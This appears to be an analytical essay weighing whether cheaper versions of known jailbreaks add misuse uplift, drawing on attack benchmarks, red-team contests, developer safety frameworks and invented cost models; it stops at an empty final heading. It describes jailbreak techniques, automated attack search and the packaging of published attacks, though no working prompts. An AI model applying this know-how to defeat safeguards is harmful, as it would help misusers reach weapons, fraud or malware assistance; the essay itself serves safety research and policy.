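# Should cheaper versions of known jailbreaks count as misuse uplift?

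## What a cheaper jailbreak is and what misuse uplift means

A jailbreak is a technique that gets an AI model to give help its safeguards should block, such as working malware or directions for a fraud. Researchers have published many jailbreaks, partly so that developers can fix the weaknesses behind them. Some of this work unblocks requests that no earlier method could, but much of it makes a known kind of attack faster, cheaper or easier to run. People who work on AI safety disagree about whether such improvements add to misuse, and so about how freely researchers should release them.

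*Fast Adversarial Attacks with Gradient Prediction* (2026), published in May by Ciosek, Felicioni and two colleagues, all at Spotify, presents a method for speeding up attacks on models. On one small open model, it raised the number of successful attacks per second by 532 per cent, from 0.65 to 4.11, while the share of prompts on which the attack worked fell from 12.6 to 6.8 per cent. That attack alters the numbers into which a model converts its input, so nobody could type it into a chatbot. For attacks made of text the gain was smaller, between 2 and 2.4 times wherever the attack worked at all. According to the paper's ethics statement, the method may help authorised testers but may also make it cheaper to search for harmful outputs. The statement says the saving "has dual-use implications, even though the underlying attack objectives already exist", where dual use means useful to both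 attackers and defenders. Both claims seem right, and the hard part is deciding how much the dual-use implications matter given that the attack objectives already exist.

### The basic terms

Developers protect a model in layers. They train it to refuse certain requests and add classifiers, smaller AI systems that check requests or answers and block the harmful ones. They also monitor accounts for suspicious use and limit who may use the riskiest abilities. The *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which sets out how Claude's maker, Anthropic, manages catastrophic risks, includes classifiers, access controls and bounties for outsiders who report flaws among the protections against help with chemical and biological weapons. A jailbreak may defeat one layer but not the others, so a prompt that talks a model out of refusing is of little use if a classifier then blocks the answer.

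*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), an evidence survey that over 100 experts helped prepare, defines jailbreaking in terms of "prompts designed to bypass safeguards and make an AI system produce harmful content". This is slightly too narrow, since some attacks leave the prompt alone and change the settings that control how the model picks its words. Many jailbreaks get one answer to one question, whereas a universal jailbreak is a single technique that unblocks a wide range of harmful requests. Red teams, people with permission to attack a system to find its weaknesses, look for both kinds. They use much the same methods as criminals would, so a faster method interests both groups.

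*MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026), a standard test from an industry consortium, defines a hazard as a category of harm, such as violent crime; an attack as the mechanism that brings on the hazardous behaviour; and risk as the combination of a harmful outcome's likelihood and severity. Making a jailbreak more efficient changes the attack but not the hazard. If it raises the risk, it probably does so by making a harmful outcome more likely, because more people try or the same people try more often.

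The usual score for an attack is its attack success rate, the number of successful attempts divided by the number of requests tried. Chu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *JailbreakRadar*, ran 17 attacks against nine models with 160 forbidden questions and used another AI model to judge the answers. With no attack, the models already answered 42 per cent of the questions, mostly in milder categories. They answered 94 per cent of questions about passing off AI output without disclosure and 3 per cent of those about illegal activities. An overall score of 57 per cent therefore overstates what an attack achieved. The MLCommons test deals with this by putting each request to the model first in plain form and then in disguised form. Chu and colleagues also concede that they lacked the expertise to judge the quality of the jailbroken answers or to compare them with harmful knowledge from other sources.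 That comparison is needed to tell whether a jailbreak made a person more dangerous.

### What a cheaper attack saves

A jailbreak can be "cheaper" in several ways. Ciosek and colleagues cut computing, which matters most for attacks that run an automatic search on the attacker's own hardware. Against a commercial model, the tighter limit is often the number of queries, the requests an attacker must send to the target before one works. Queries cost money because companies charge by the token (a word or a piece of one), so a long jailbreak prompt makes every request more expensive. Attacks also vary in how long they take, from no time at all to days, and in how much human skill they need. Turning a specialist's method into a program that a beginner can run may save a lot of skill, but measures of computing won't show it. Attackers also risk exposure, because every attempt against a monitored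 service gives the developer another chance to notice the account and ban it.

An improvement can make a jailbreak better in one of these respects and worse in another. In the result from Ciosek and colleagues, the attack became faster but its success rate roughly halved. That trade is worthwhile if the attacker has downloaded the model, since nobody is watching the failures. A similar trade could be a bad one on a monitored service, because each success would come with about twice as many failed attempts.

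### Search cost and use cost

The search cost of a jailbreak, *S*, is what it takes to find one that works. The use cost, *u*, is what it takes to apply it to each request. The total cost of *n* requests is therefore *S* + *nu*, or an average of *S*/*n* + *u* per request. As *n* grows, the search cost adds less to this average.

One attack in the comparison by Chu and colleagues fits this pattern closely. It trains a second AI model to write jailbreak prompts. The whole run took 1,324 minutes on average for the 160 questions, or a little over eight minutes per question, but writing the prompts took only about 40 of those minutes. After training, a new prompt therefore takes about 15 seconds, and over 16,000 questions the average time, including training, would drop to about 20 seconds per question.

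The table shows how widely the attacks differ. The times and success rates are the averages Chu and colleagues report, or the range of those averages when a row covers several attacks.

| Kind of attack | Time for 160 questions | Questions answered |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | – | 42% |
| Ready-made prompts from the internet | zero | 43–62% |
| Simple disguises of the question | zero | 16–30% |
| Disguises that an AI model helps to write | 492 minutes | 63% |
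| Changed settings, ordinary question | 341 minutes | 68% |
| Automatic search starting from a known prompt | 338–699 minutes | 58–87% |
| Search guided by feedback from the model | 578–2,162 minutes | 45–65% |
| A second model trained to write the prompts | 1,324 minutes | 34% |

Slower attacks were not reliably more successful. The slowest took 2,162 minutes, about 13 and a half minutes per question, and succeeded on 57 per cent of the questions. The most successful took about 686 minutes on the same five open models and succeeded on 85 per cent. Chu and colleagues advise reading the times qualitatively, since many of the attacks call outside services whose speed varies. The differences between methods are more useful than the times themselves, which are a poor guide to how long a jailbreak takes now because the models date from 2024 or earlier.

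Prompt length varied just as much. The attack that only changes the settings sends the bare question, which is about 15 tokens, while the ready-made prompts averaged more than 670. So the attacks that were easiest for a newcomer to find were among the most expensive to use, at least where the attacker pays by the token.

The zeros in the table are the running times Chu and colleagues assigned to ready-made prompts, which they took from a public website where users voted for the best ones. Somebody had to write those prompts, but only once. A jailbreak is usually a piece of text or a short program that takes almost no effort to copy, so one person can do the search for thousands of others.

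A jailbreak found on one model may fail on another. Chu and colleagues made prompts for one open model and tried them on other models. Prompts from the most successful attack still worked on 99 per cent of the questions put to OpenAI's GPT-3.5, but prompts from the slowest attack averaged 35 per cent across the other models, which was worse than asking the plain question. A shared jailbreak also stops working once a developer blocks it, and then somebody has to search for a new one.

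A lower search cost therefore mostly benefits people who have to search for a jailbreak, such as a red team with a new model to test or an attacker whose old jailbreak has stopped working. It does little for someone who would have copied an existing jailbreak anyway. A lower use cost benefits everyone who uses the jailbreak, on every request.

### Uplift and the baseline

Misuse uplift is the added ability to cause harm that a person gains, compared with what that person could do anyway. The comparison is the difficult part. Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, define the quantity as "the marginal increase in a user's ability to cause harm" beyond what conventional tools already allow, and they propose measuring it as a ratio:

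*U* = performance of people with the AI ÷ performance of people without it

A ratio of 1 means no uplift, and a ratio of 5 means people did five times as well with the AI. The recommended method tests people with ordinary tools such as web search, the AI on its own, and people working with the AI. The AI-only test helps show whether the people contributed anything or just passed on the model's work.

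Marginal risk is a closely related idea. Bengio and colleagues define it as the risk that releasing a model adds to that "already posed by existing models or other technologies". Anthropic uses a related term, "marginal risk analysis", for the argument that its own systems add relatively little risk given the risks that other companies' systems pose anyway. If a decision to go ahead relies heavily on that argument, Anthropic's board must approve the risk assessment.

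Developers define the baseline, the tools and information an attacker already has, differently. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* of May 2026 places a model in the second of three tiers for biological and chemical risk if it gives novices "meaningful counterfactual assistance" in creating known threats, compared with the tools available in 2021. A model meets Anthropic's threshold for known weapons if it can "significantly help individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds". Anthropic's baseline for novel weapons is a world whose best AI models are those of 2023.

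All these definitions concern models. Applying them to a paper about a jailbreak means comparing an attacker who has the new method with one who has only the old ones, and the result depends heavily on the choice of baseline. A 2021 baseline predates ChatGPT and so includes no jailbreaks of modern chatbots, which means that everything such a jailbreak unlocks counts as uplift. If the baseline moves with the state of the art, it includes each method once it is published, so only the latest saving counts, and that will usually look small. Yet if ten improvements in a row each halve the cost, an attack becomes about a thousand times cheaper, even though each saving looks small on its own.

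### New ability or lower cost

Even with the baseline settled, "uplift" can mean two things. It may cover only harm that someone couldn't do before, or it may also cover harm they could already do but that now takes less time, skill or money. The developers' documents contain both senses.

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, compares the policies of twelve developers in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). Meta ties its most serious threshold to whether a model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic scenario, which sounds like new ability. The threshold is less strict than that wording suggests, since some of Meta's scenarios describe attacks carried out "for significantly less than cost of services on black market". For Magic, a company that builds coding models, one warning sign is that an expert attacker's cost of finding unknown software flaws, or of breaking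 critical infrastructure, is "reduced by at least 10x". The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI counts "significantly lowering the barriers to entry for malicious actors" as a source of risk in its own right.

OpenAI uses both senses in one document. A model reaches the second tier for cyber risk by "removing existing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations", for example by automating existing attacks and increasing their volume. The third tier requires finding unknown flaws in hardened systems or devising new strategies of attack. For biological and chemical weapons, by contrast, a model that only "lowers barriers to experts" stays in the lowest tier. Making harm easier therefore counts, but how much depends on the kind of harm and on who is helped.

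Amazon's threshold is "material uplift (beyond other publicly available research or tools)". *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) notes that Amazon's framework never defines how much uplift is material. Anthropic comes closer to addressing the effort a jailbreak takes when it recommends safeguards that are difficult to "reliably, sustainably circumvent". By that standard, a jailbreak that works only occasionally is tolerable, but making it reliable would matter even if it produced no new kinds of answers.

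A ratio does not remove the ambiguity. Vaccaro and colleagues allow performance to be accuracy, quality or items processed per minute, and the choice can change which method looks better. In the result from Ciosek and colleagues, the new method is about 6.3 times as good as the old one when measured by successes per second, but about half as good when measured by the share of prompts on which it works. Neither number measures uplift itself, since nobody in the experiment attempted a harmful task, but anyone studying the uplift from a cheaper jailbreak would have to make the same choice.

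Vaccaro and colleagues do distinguish new ability. If people without the AI score zero, the ratio becomes infinite, and they treat that as a "novel-capability flag" that calls for the closest scrutiny. For a cheaper jailbreak, though, whether someone's score is zero can depend on patience. Suppose a known method takes two days to get working and a would-be fraudster gives up after an afternoon. The fraudster's baseline is zero in practice, so cutting the two days to an hour lets the fraudster do something new, even though the method unlocks nothing that it didn't unlock before. A determined gang that would have spent the two days anyway only saves time. How often the improvement creates new ability therefore depends on how many people would give up as the fraudster did, which is an empirical question that a definition of uplift can't settle.

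## The case for counting lower attack costs as uplift

Some people count a cheaper jailbreak as uplift because they think would-be misusers often behave like the fraudster who gives up after an afternoon. Their argument has four steps:

1. No safeguard is perfect, so safeguards protect the public by making misuse costly.
2. That cost puts off some people who would otherwise misuse a model.
3. An efficiency improvement lowers the cost those people face.
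4. So more of them try, and more of them succeed.

A cheaper version of a known jailbreak could lead to extra harm without unlocking any new answers. Brundage, Avin and colleagues (2018) made an early version of this argument about AI in general in *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence*. They expected AI to make familiar attacks cheaper, so that more people could carry them out, existing attackers could strike more often, and more targets would be worth attacking.

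### Why safeguards work through cost

Anthropic concedes in *Redeploying Fable 5*, its statement of 30 June 2026, that making any model fully robust to jailbreaks is probably impossible. It claims instead that its classifiers "make successful jailbreaks very costly and high-effort to produce", with further layers of defence behind them. Part of the difficulty comes from a safety margin, since the classifiers deliberately block many requests that are probably harmless. A weak jailbreak may unlock only some of those requests, so the attacker has to keep working to reach anything dangerous.

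The American policy group ARI argues that since vulnerabilities will always exist, defenders should deter attackers by "raising the difficulty, expense, and risk of attack". Safeguard tests follow the same logic. In a test Anthropic reported in early 2025, it offered up to $15,000 to anyone who could get a guarded model to answer ten forbidden questions with one jailbreak. None of the 183 participants succeeded, despite spending an estimated 3,000 hours or more over two months. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), on a later version of the same defence, reports that in over 1,700 hours of red-teaming, no attack drew answers to all eight target questions as detailed as an undefended model's. Both results measure a safeguard's strength partly in hours of failed effort. By that measure, a method that does the same work in a tenth of the hours weakens the safeguard.

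Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025), in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, turn this into a calculation. A red team first measures *E*(*r*), the time it takes to get *r* harmful requests past the safeguards. If those requests would take a novice *r*/*Q* days with an unrestricted model, where *Q* is the number of requests per day, then reaching the same chance of success with the safeguarded model takes

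*r*/*Q* + *E*(*r*) days.

The developer then compares this total with estimates of how long novices would be willing to spend. In an invented example, a project takes 20 days with unrestricted help, and evading the safeguards adds 30. A novice willing to spend only 30 days wouldn't finish. If a better jailbreak cuts the added time to three days, the total falls to 23 and the same novice would finish. So under this method, a faster jailbreak already counts as added risk, whether or not it unlocks anything new.

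However, the calculation by Clymer and colleagues assumes a fixed number of attempts per year, so it covers people who start and run out of time but not people who never start because of the cost.

### Who decides to try

A simple entry model fills the gap. A person tries if

*pV* > *C* + *L*,

where *p* is the chance of success, *V* is what success is worth to that person, *C* is the cost and *L* is the expected penalty (the chance of getting caught times the loss that would follow). Put differently, *pV* − *L* is the most the person would pay for a jailbreak, if the jailbreak is the only cost.

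The figures in this example are invented. A would-be extortionist has a 10 per cent chance of making $50,000, so *pV* is $5,000. There is also a 1 per cent chance of a punishment as bad as losing $100,000, so *L* is $1,000. The extortionist would therefore pay up to $4,000 for a jailbreak, and a price cut from $10,000 to $1,000 would make the attack worthwhile. A cut from $20 to $2 is just as large in proportion but makes no difference, since the extortionist would have gone ahead at $20.

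Now take 1,000 people who would all like to misuse the model and sort them by the most they would pay.

| Most the person would pay | Number of people |
|---|---|
| Over $10,000 | 20 |
| $1,000 to $10,000 | 180 |
| $20 to $1,000 | 300 |
| $2 to $20 | 10 |
| Under $2 | 490 |

When the price of an attack falls from $10,000 to $1,000, the number of people who try it rises from 20 to 200. When the price falls from $20 to $2, the number rises from 500 to 510. Both cuts are tenfold, but the first adds 180 people and the second adds ten, because the increase depends on how many people have spending limits between the old price and the new one.

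The cut from $10,000 to $1,000 won't necessarily bring in more people than the cut from $20 to $2. If the 180 and the 10 in the table were swapped, the second cut would bring in more. The reason to expect few people in the gap between $2 and $20 is that most crimes have other costs. If the extortionist also needs $500 for stolen accounts and ways to move the money, the first cut lowers the total by 86 per cent, from $10,500 to $1,500, while the second lowers it by about 3 per cent, from $520 to $502. Abuse that needs only the model's answer, such as a stream of abusive messages, has almost no other costs, so a saving of $18 could matter a good deal.

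Some attackers don't weigh gains against costs in this way. A person who wants to kill many people may value success so highly that they would be stopped only if *C* exceeded the money or time they have. Clymer and colleagues define a novice as someone with less than $30,000 available. A novice with $3,000 can pay $1,000 but not $10,000, and would barely notice the difference between $20 and $2.

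Defences in other fields also depend on price. *Security Without Detection* (2025) analyses a scheme for small networked devices that makes attackers use computing power and time on every attempt. Under its baseline assumptions, 10,000 attempts cost the attacker about $147 and the defender about half a cent. But the attacker's cost ranges from $312 down to $1.10 depending on the assumed price of computing, so cheaper computing could remove most of the deterrent even if the defence stayed the same.

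Small savings may also have no effect until they add up. In *Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security* (2026), a mathematical model of deterrence, the defender deters attack once the rate of discovering weaknesses times the rate of repairing them reaches a threshold. Defence beyond that threshold doesn't reduce the modelled loss. Presumably a defence well above the threshold could still deter a somewhat cheaper attack, but one just above it could not. With many attackers the change would be more gradual, because each has a different threshold.

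The inferences from a cheaper jailbreak to a lower cost for the attacker, and from more attempts to more harm, are less secure. Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Leaderboard*, a comparison of safeguards by the testing organisation FAR.AI, warn that an attacker stopped by one model's safeguards can look for another model. The relevant *C* is therefore the cost of the cheapest route to any model good enough for the job. A cheaper jailbreak for the best-defended model does not help an attacker who can do the same thing with a weakly defended one.

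The newcomers are people who found the attack barely worth trying. They tend to have a lower chance of success or less to gain, so ten times as many attackers probably won't produce ten times as many successes. Victims may still lose a lot, since *V* measures only what the attack is worth to the attacker. Someone who releases malware to make a few hundred dollars can cost a hospital millions.

The argument so far also assumes that the expense and effort of an attack deter people. In *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?*, a 2026 interview on the Cognitive Revolution podcast, FAR.AI's chief executive, Adam Gleave, says that having to find a separate jailbreak for every question is enough to deter a lot of attackers. Gleave is an experienced tester, but the record of actual misuse is better evidence than his judgement.

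### Repeated attacks

A lower price can also increase harm from people who were attacking already. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, break the expected damage from a type of cyberattack into four factors, which in simple form multiply:

expected damage per year = attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success

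Murray and colleagues call an increase in the number of attacks "volume uplift" and list it alongside "efficacy uplift", a higher chance of success. If a cheaper jailbreak doubled both the number of attackers and the attempts each one made, expected damage would rise fourfold with no change in what any single attack could do. No single factor accounted for most of the added risk in their nine scenarios, which concern AI help in general. The risk figures are estimates by experts and by AI models playing experts, and Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact numbers for decisions. The nine human experts, who assessed one scenario, also disagreed much more about the number of attackers and attempts, which a cheaper jailbreak would mainly affect, than about the chance of success.

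Repairs strengthen the volume argument because each one forces attackers to search for a new jailbreak. According to Gleave, an expert needs weeks to find a universal jailbreak for the best-defended models, and developers can then retrain their classifiers fairly cheaply to block it. He compares such a jailbreak to a zero-day, a software flaw unknown to its maker, which attackers lose once they use it widely enough for somebody to notice.

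Suppose, with figures that are also invented, that a gang can spend $20,000 a year on jailbreaks and each one lasts two weeks. If each search for a jailbreak costs $10,000, the gang can afford two, which give it four weeks of access. At $1,000 it can afford twenty, or forty weeks of access. At $20 it can have access all year for $520, so a cut to $2 saves it $468 but gives it no more access.

Finding the next jailbreak may also be easier than finding the first. Timm and colleagues expect exact copies of public prompts to work poorly because companies block them, but they found that testers could adapt the underlying techniques. They collected 67 of these techniques, mostly from public sources, and counted over 100 million valid ways to combine and vary them. A tool that cheaply generates and tests new variants could therefore help an attacker keep finding working jailbreaks after many repairs,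 as long as developers block individual prompts and not the techniques behind them.

### Skill in a package

Some barriers to an attack are hard to state in dollars because the attacker lacks the skill to run the method at any price. Brundage and colleagues give the example of spear phishing, which uses fraudulent messages written for a particular victim. Researching the victim and writing something plausible used to take skilled work, and they foresaw that with enough automation the attacker might not even need to speak the victim's language.

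Jailbreaking takes skill too, and FAR.AI's tests give some idea of how much that skill helps. Timm and colleagues tried 1,000 random combinations of their techniques and 500 combinations guided by an expert. Against xAI's Grok 4.5, 6 per cent of the random combinations were universal jailbreaks in at least one field, such as explosives or cyberattacks, compared with 77 per cent of the guided ones. For Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, the rates were 2 and 46 per cent. The expert mostly exploited the same weak points that random search had found, so the guidance mainly made the search more efficient. A program that made the expert's choices automatically would give a beginner much the same advantage. However, neither approach produced a universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

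Anthropic distinguishes expertise in hacking from expertise in handling AI models, and the difference affects who gains from a packaged tool. People who start using jailbreaks because the price has fallen tend to be marginal attackers, but those who start because they no longer need prompting skill may be very capable, such as an experienced malware writer who has never learned to jailbreak a chatbot.

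Gleave cites Cambridge research that the terrorist group Boko Haram trains its members to jailbreak models. The training suggests that lack of skill is a real obstacle, which a good tool would reduce. It also suggests that this group could overcome the obstacle without such a tool, so the people a tool would newly enable are probably those with no organisation to teach them.

### Whose costs fall

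Much of the research on efficiency saves computing in a laboratory, which ordinary misusers don't pay for. A scammer who copies a prompt from a website doesn't run a search to find one. Gleave says many of the most effective techniques aren't technical and are more like persuading a gullible person. Faster hardware or better mathematics would seem to add little to those techniques.

Misusers can benefit from a search that somebody else ran. Clymer and colleagues expect people with no harmful aims to find and share jailbreaks, including universal ones, which novices could then use. In their hypothetical example, a developer also buys jailbreaks on black markets whenever the price falls to a level a novice might pay. If finding a jailbreak costs a seller $1,000 instead of $10,000, competition may lower the price for buyers who couldn't have found one themselves, and the developer would then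 have many more jailbreaks to buy.

This answers the objection only where the saving reaches the misuser. The laboratory method must produce something that works on the model the misuser wants to use, and somebody must share or sell it before the developer fixes the weakness. The fastest attack from Ciosek and colleagues does poorly on this test because it produces no prompt to pass on. Their faster text attacks do produce prompts, but Gleave says that prompts found by searching inside an open model now transfer less well to commercial models, because companies train their models in increasingly different ways. Attackers who download an open model don't have that problem, but they hardly need the saving. FAR.AI has never taken more than a few hours to break a leading open model, so further savings there look more like the cut from $20 to $2.

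The objection has much less force against improvements that reduce the number of queries to a commercial service. An outside attacker pays for those queries and risks a ban with each suspicious one. Gleave suggests requiring a deposit of, say, $500, which a banned user would lose. A method that gets ten accounts banned could then cost $5,000 in deposits alone, compared with $500 for a method that loses only one. The objection is also weak against packaged skill, because people who use the package would otherwise have had to learn the skill themselves.

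The strongest case is probably a cheaper adaptive search, which uses the target's responses to improve the next attempt. Timm and colleagues left these methods out of their tests, noting that they are powerful but often more complex and expensive. Gleave considers them especially potent when combined with persuasion. Some models withstood all 1,500 of FAR.AI's fixed combinations. If a new method cut an adaptive search against those models from weeks of expert work to an afternoon, it would remove much of the effort that their safeguards depend on.

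## The case that cheaper attacks mostly serve defenders

A method that cuts the expert work in a jailbreak from weeks to an afternoon saves that time for red teams as well as criminals. People who expect red teams to benefit more argue that a faster version of a known jailbreak gives criminals nothing they couldn't already get, that testers run far more attacks than criminals do, or that jailbreaking is a small part of the work a serious crime takes. Each argument holds only for some attackers.

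### Nothing new is unlocked

Van hamme, in *Jailbreaking*, an undated article for the security company Blue41, says that a jailbreak currently gives people little they couldn't get from search engines, textbooks or online communities. Attackers also prefer the easiest route, which may be a capable open model from which somebody has already removed the safeguards. *Blind Compliance* (2026), which links jailbreaking to research on coercive control, similarly argues that its own publication seemed more likely to give security researchers new ideas than to spread the attacks, because jailbreaks already circulate freely among the people who use them.

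On this argument, a more efficient version of a known jailbreak provides no uplift. The old method is public, so it belongs in the baseline, and the new method gets the same answers out of the same models. A person who has the new method therefore can't obtain anything that was out of reach before.

Van hamme's baseline is wider than this, because it includes textbooks and open models as well as old jailbreaks. If those sources are good enough for an attacker, no jailbreak provides uplift, and the resources it takes hardly matter. But that depends on how much more the guarded models can do, which is why Van hamme calls the present situation temporary.

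The narrower baseline, which contains only the old jailbreaks, doesn't have this problem, but it does require the old jailbreak to still work. Fang, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Jailbreak Foundry*, ran 30 published attacks against OpenAI's GPT-5.1, and six of them never succeeded, including two from 2023. A cheaper version that also fails is harmless. If the new version succeeds where the old one fails, it gives attackers a new capability against that model, and it is a mistake to call it an efficiency improvement.

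Even where the old jailbreak works, the conclusion follows only if uplift means new answers. That definition leaves out people like the fraudster who gives up after an afternoon. Under OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, a model reaches the High level, which requires safeguards, if it "could amplify existing pathways to severe harm". It would be odd to count amplification by a model but not by a jailbreak. The argument does hold for severity, because a pure efficiency improvement can make a given kind of misuse more frequent but can't make the worst single case worse than the old method allowed.

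### Who runs the most attacks

The second argument is that cheaper attacks help everyone, but help defenders most because defenders run the most attacks. In an invented example, a new method cuts the cost of an attack run from $5 to $0.50. A red team that makes 10,000 runs saves $45,000 and an attacker who makes 20 runs saves $90, so the red team gets 99.8 per cent of the combined saving. People make much the same case for fuzzers, which search for software flaws by feeding programs huge numbers of odd inputs.

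Ten thousand runs is a realistic figure for a tester. *AILuminate Security* (Goel, Parrish and colleagues, 2025) describes a draft of the MLCommons jailbreak test that applied every attack tactic to each of 1,200 requests. The tactics are numbered up to 19, which implies about 22,800 attack prompts per model and nearly 890,000 across the 39 text models tested. Testing by hand can also be large in scale. Gray Swan reports that one of its jailbreaking contests, with $60,000 in prizes, drew 41,233 submissions, of which 14,448 were confirmed jailbreaks.

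But this compares one red team with one attacker, and there may be far more attackers. If 500 people each make 20 hostile runs, together they also make 10,000 runs and save $45,000. The real ratio is uncertain, and the number of attackers was among the things that the experts consulted by Murray and colleagues disagreed about most.

The total dollars saved also don't measure how much a saving changes what someone can do. An attacker with $50 who needs 20 runs can't afford them at $5 each but can at $0.50, so a $90 saving makes the attack possible. The red team's $45,000 saving may change very little if its employer would have paid for the tests anyway. A university group with $1,000 is more like the attacker, since its budget now covers 2,000 runs instead of 200. Among defenders, cheaper attacks therefore probably help small outside testers most and the companies that make the models least.

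Cheaper attacks let testers do more runs, but this improves safety only if the extra runs find something and the developer acts on it. Running one attack on one model ten thousand times is unlikely to reveal much that the first thousand runs missed. Testers gain more by spending the money they save on different attacks or models.

### A small part of a larger bill

A serious crime may cost so much that the price of the jailbreak hardly matters. If a project cost $50,000 in total, including $300 for a jailbreak, cutting the jailbreak's price to $30 would save 0.54 per cent of the total. It is hard to imagine that saving changing anyone's decision to go ahead.

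The general formula is

share of total cost saved = *cJ* ÷ (*J* + *R*),

where *J* is the price of the jailbreak, *R* is the cost of everything else and *c* is the fraction by which the price falls. When *R* is much larger than *J*, the result is close to zero whatever the improvement. When *R* is small, the result approaches *c* itself.

*J* varied widely between models in FAR.AI's tests. According to *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, testers jailbroke Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro for under $300 each, and jailbreaking Grok in its weakest tested field cost $24. For Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, they found no universal jailbreak below an estimated $14,000. The table shows what a tenfold price cut would save at each of these prices, using two invented figures for the other costs.

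| Price of the jailbreak | Saving if other costs are $1,000 | Saving if other costs are $49,700 |
|---|---|---|
| $24 | 2.1% | 0.04% |
| $300 | 20.8% | 0.54% |
| $14,000 | 84% | 19.8% |

The $50,000 example depends on pairing a cheap jailbreak with an expensive crime. If the model is well defended and the crime is cheap, getting past the safeguard is the main expense, so a cheaper jailbreak saves the attacker most of the total and the argument reverses. Even in the expensive project, saving a fifth of the cost is enough to affect some decisions. The $14,000 is also a lower bound, so the savings in the last row could be larger.

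As a result, the argument works best as a defense of releasing cheaper attacks on weakly guarded models, where testers have the least left to learn. Testers are most interested in attacks on the best-guarded models, but a cheaper attack on those models also saves attackers the most.

A share of total cost also doesn't measure skill, so it understates how much a packaged tool helps a group that has the $50,000 but nobody who can jailbreak a model.

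### What defenders do with cheap attacks

The draft MLCommons test gives a good idea of what testers can do once attacks are cheap to run. Like the later version, it compares answers to plain and disguised requests. The requests cover 12 kinds of hazard, and an automatic attack generator disguised them with tactics such as role-play, misdirection and translation. The same AI judge marked both sets of answers, and Goel and colleagues call the difference between the two safe rates the resilience gap:

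resilience gap = safe rate on plain requests − safe rate under attack

On average, the 39 text models gave safe answers to 79.89 per cent of plain requests and 60.07 per cent of disguised ones, a gap of just under 20 percentage points. No model did better under attack, and 35 of the 39 dropped by at least one of the test's five grades. In a smaller trial on five models that accept images, the gap was about 25 points. These figures are rough because the judge passed 17.1 per cent of harmful answers as safe and flagged 29.7 per cent of safe ones as harmful in a check against 921 labelled examples. Goel and colleagues consider the judge too inaccurate for the finished test but consistent enough to compare models.

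They tested only open models, chose them to cover as many as possible with the time and money available, and skipped any that didn't run properly. So time and money limit what a large, well-connected group of testers can cover, and coverage mattered a good deal. The two most effective tactics lowered safe rates sharply and the least effective hardly at all, yet every tactic but one cut at least one model's safe rate by more than 30 points. A tester with the time and money to try only a few tactics might easily miss the one that breaks a particular model.

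All the tactics came from widely known public attacks, but Goel and colleagues didn't name the tactics or the papers behind them, and they described the attacks privately to the models' owners. Defenders can evidently use cheap attacks without releasing the finished tool publicly. This weakens the case for unrestricted release, although the MLCommons team relied on methods that other researchers had published.

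A fixed set of attacks also goes out of date. Fang and colleagues say that new attacks usually reach test suites weeks or months after publication, because an engineer has to read each paper, rebuild the attack and check that it behaves as described. In their slides for ICML 2026, a machine-learning conference, they describe a "growing coverage gap" between a test suite frozen at its release and the attacks that keep appearing. They cite a collection of 258 jailbreak papers from 2022 to 2024.

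Jailbreak Foundry uses AI agents to do the engineer's work. One agent reads the paper and writes a plan, a second writes the code, and a third compares the code with the plan line by line and sends it back if anything is missing. The finished code plugs into a shared library, which on average supplies 82.5 per cent of the code an attack needs. Fang and colleagues rebuilt 30 attacks this way in an average of 28.2 minutes each. The rebuilt attacks' success rates were on average 0.26 percentage points above the published ones. That average understates the error because overshoots and undershoots cancel out, but the typical miss was still only 5.7 points.

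They then ran all 30 attacks on ten models under the same conditions. On average, the attacks succeeded 29.5 per cent of the time against GPT-5.1, but the rates for individual attacks ranged from zero to 94 per cent. OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B looked much safer, with an average of about 9 per cent, but one attack succeeded 82 per cent of the time. A test suite without that attack would have missed the model's worst weakness. This is probably the best evidence that cheap attacks help defenders, because the weaknesses appeared only when someone had the resources to try many attacks side by side.

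The same experiments weaken the claim that a packaged version of a public attack adds nothing. For five of the attacks, Fang and colleagues had the agents work once from the paper alone and once with the original researchers' code too. The average success rate was 66.5 per cent without the code and 86.3 per cent with it. The five weren't a random sample, and the benefit ranged from about 5 points for the simplest attack to nearly 49 for a more complicated one. Still, a public method can be hard to get working. Fang and colleagues, who released their system's code, acknowledge that making known jailbreaks easier to reproduce and run at scale may lower the barrier to misuse.

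Packaging has since become simpler. *Paper2Skill* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) turns a paper into structured instructions that an AI model can apply to any test request, with no new attack code. Across six methods, this took an average of about 33,166 tokens per paper, while writing each test case took about 70,317. Over 100 test cases of one method, packaging would account for less than half a per cent of the tokens. It mainly saves the specialist's time, which helps a small test team and an unskilled attacker in much the same way. The packages are also less faithful to the original methods than the averages suggest. Their mean success rate was 72.65 per cent, against 72.86 per cent in the original papers, but individual methods came out from 34 points too low to 37.5 points too high.

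Attacks that need less computing have defensive uses besides finding flaws. The Center for AI Safety's *Diffusion LLMs for Adversarial Attack Generation* describes an automatic method that needs less computing than its rivals and uses a small open model to write its prompts. Those prompts worked on GPT-5 for 53 per cent of harmful goals, compared with 13 per cent for the next best automatic method. The Center notes that such methods could also produce examples for training classifiers to recognise attacks. *Risk Under Pressure* (2026) measures a model's strength partly by the computing an attacker needs to reach a 50 per cent risk of breaking it. With a measure of that kind, a tester who has only slow attacks will overestimate the computing needed, and may declare a safeguard adequate when a criminal with a faster method could defeat it.

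### Rando's objection

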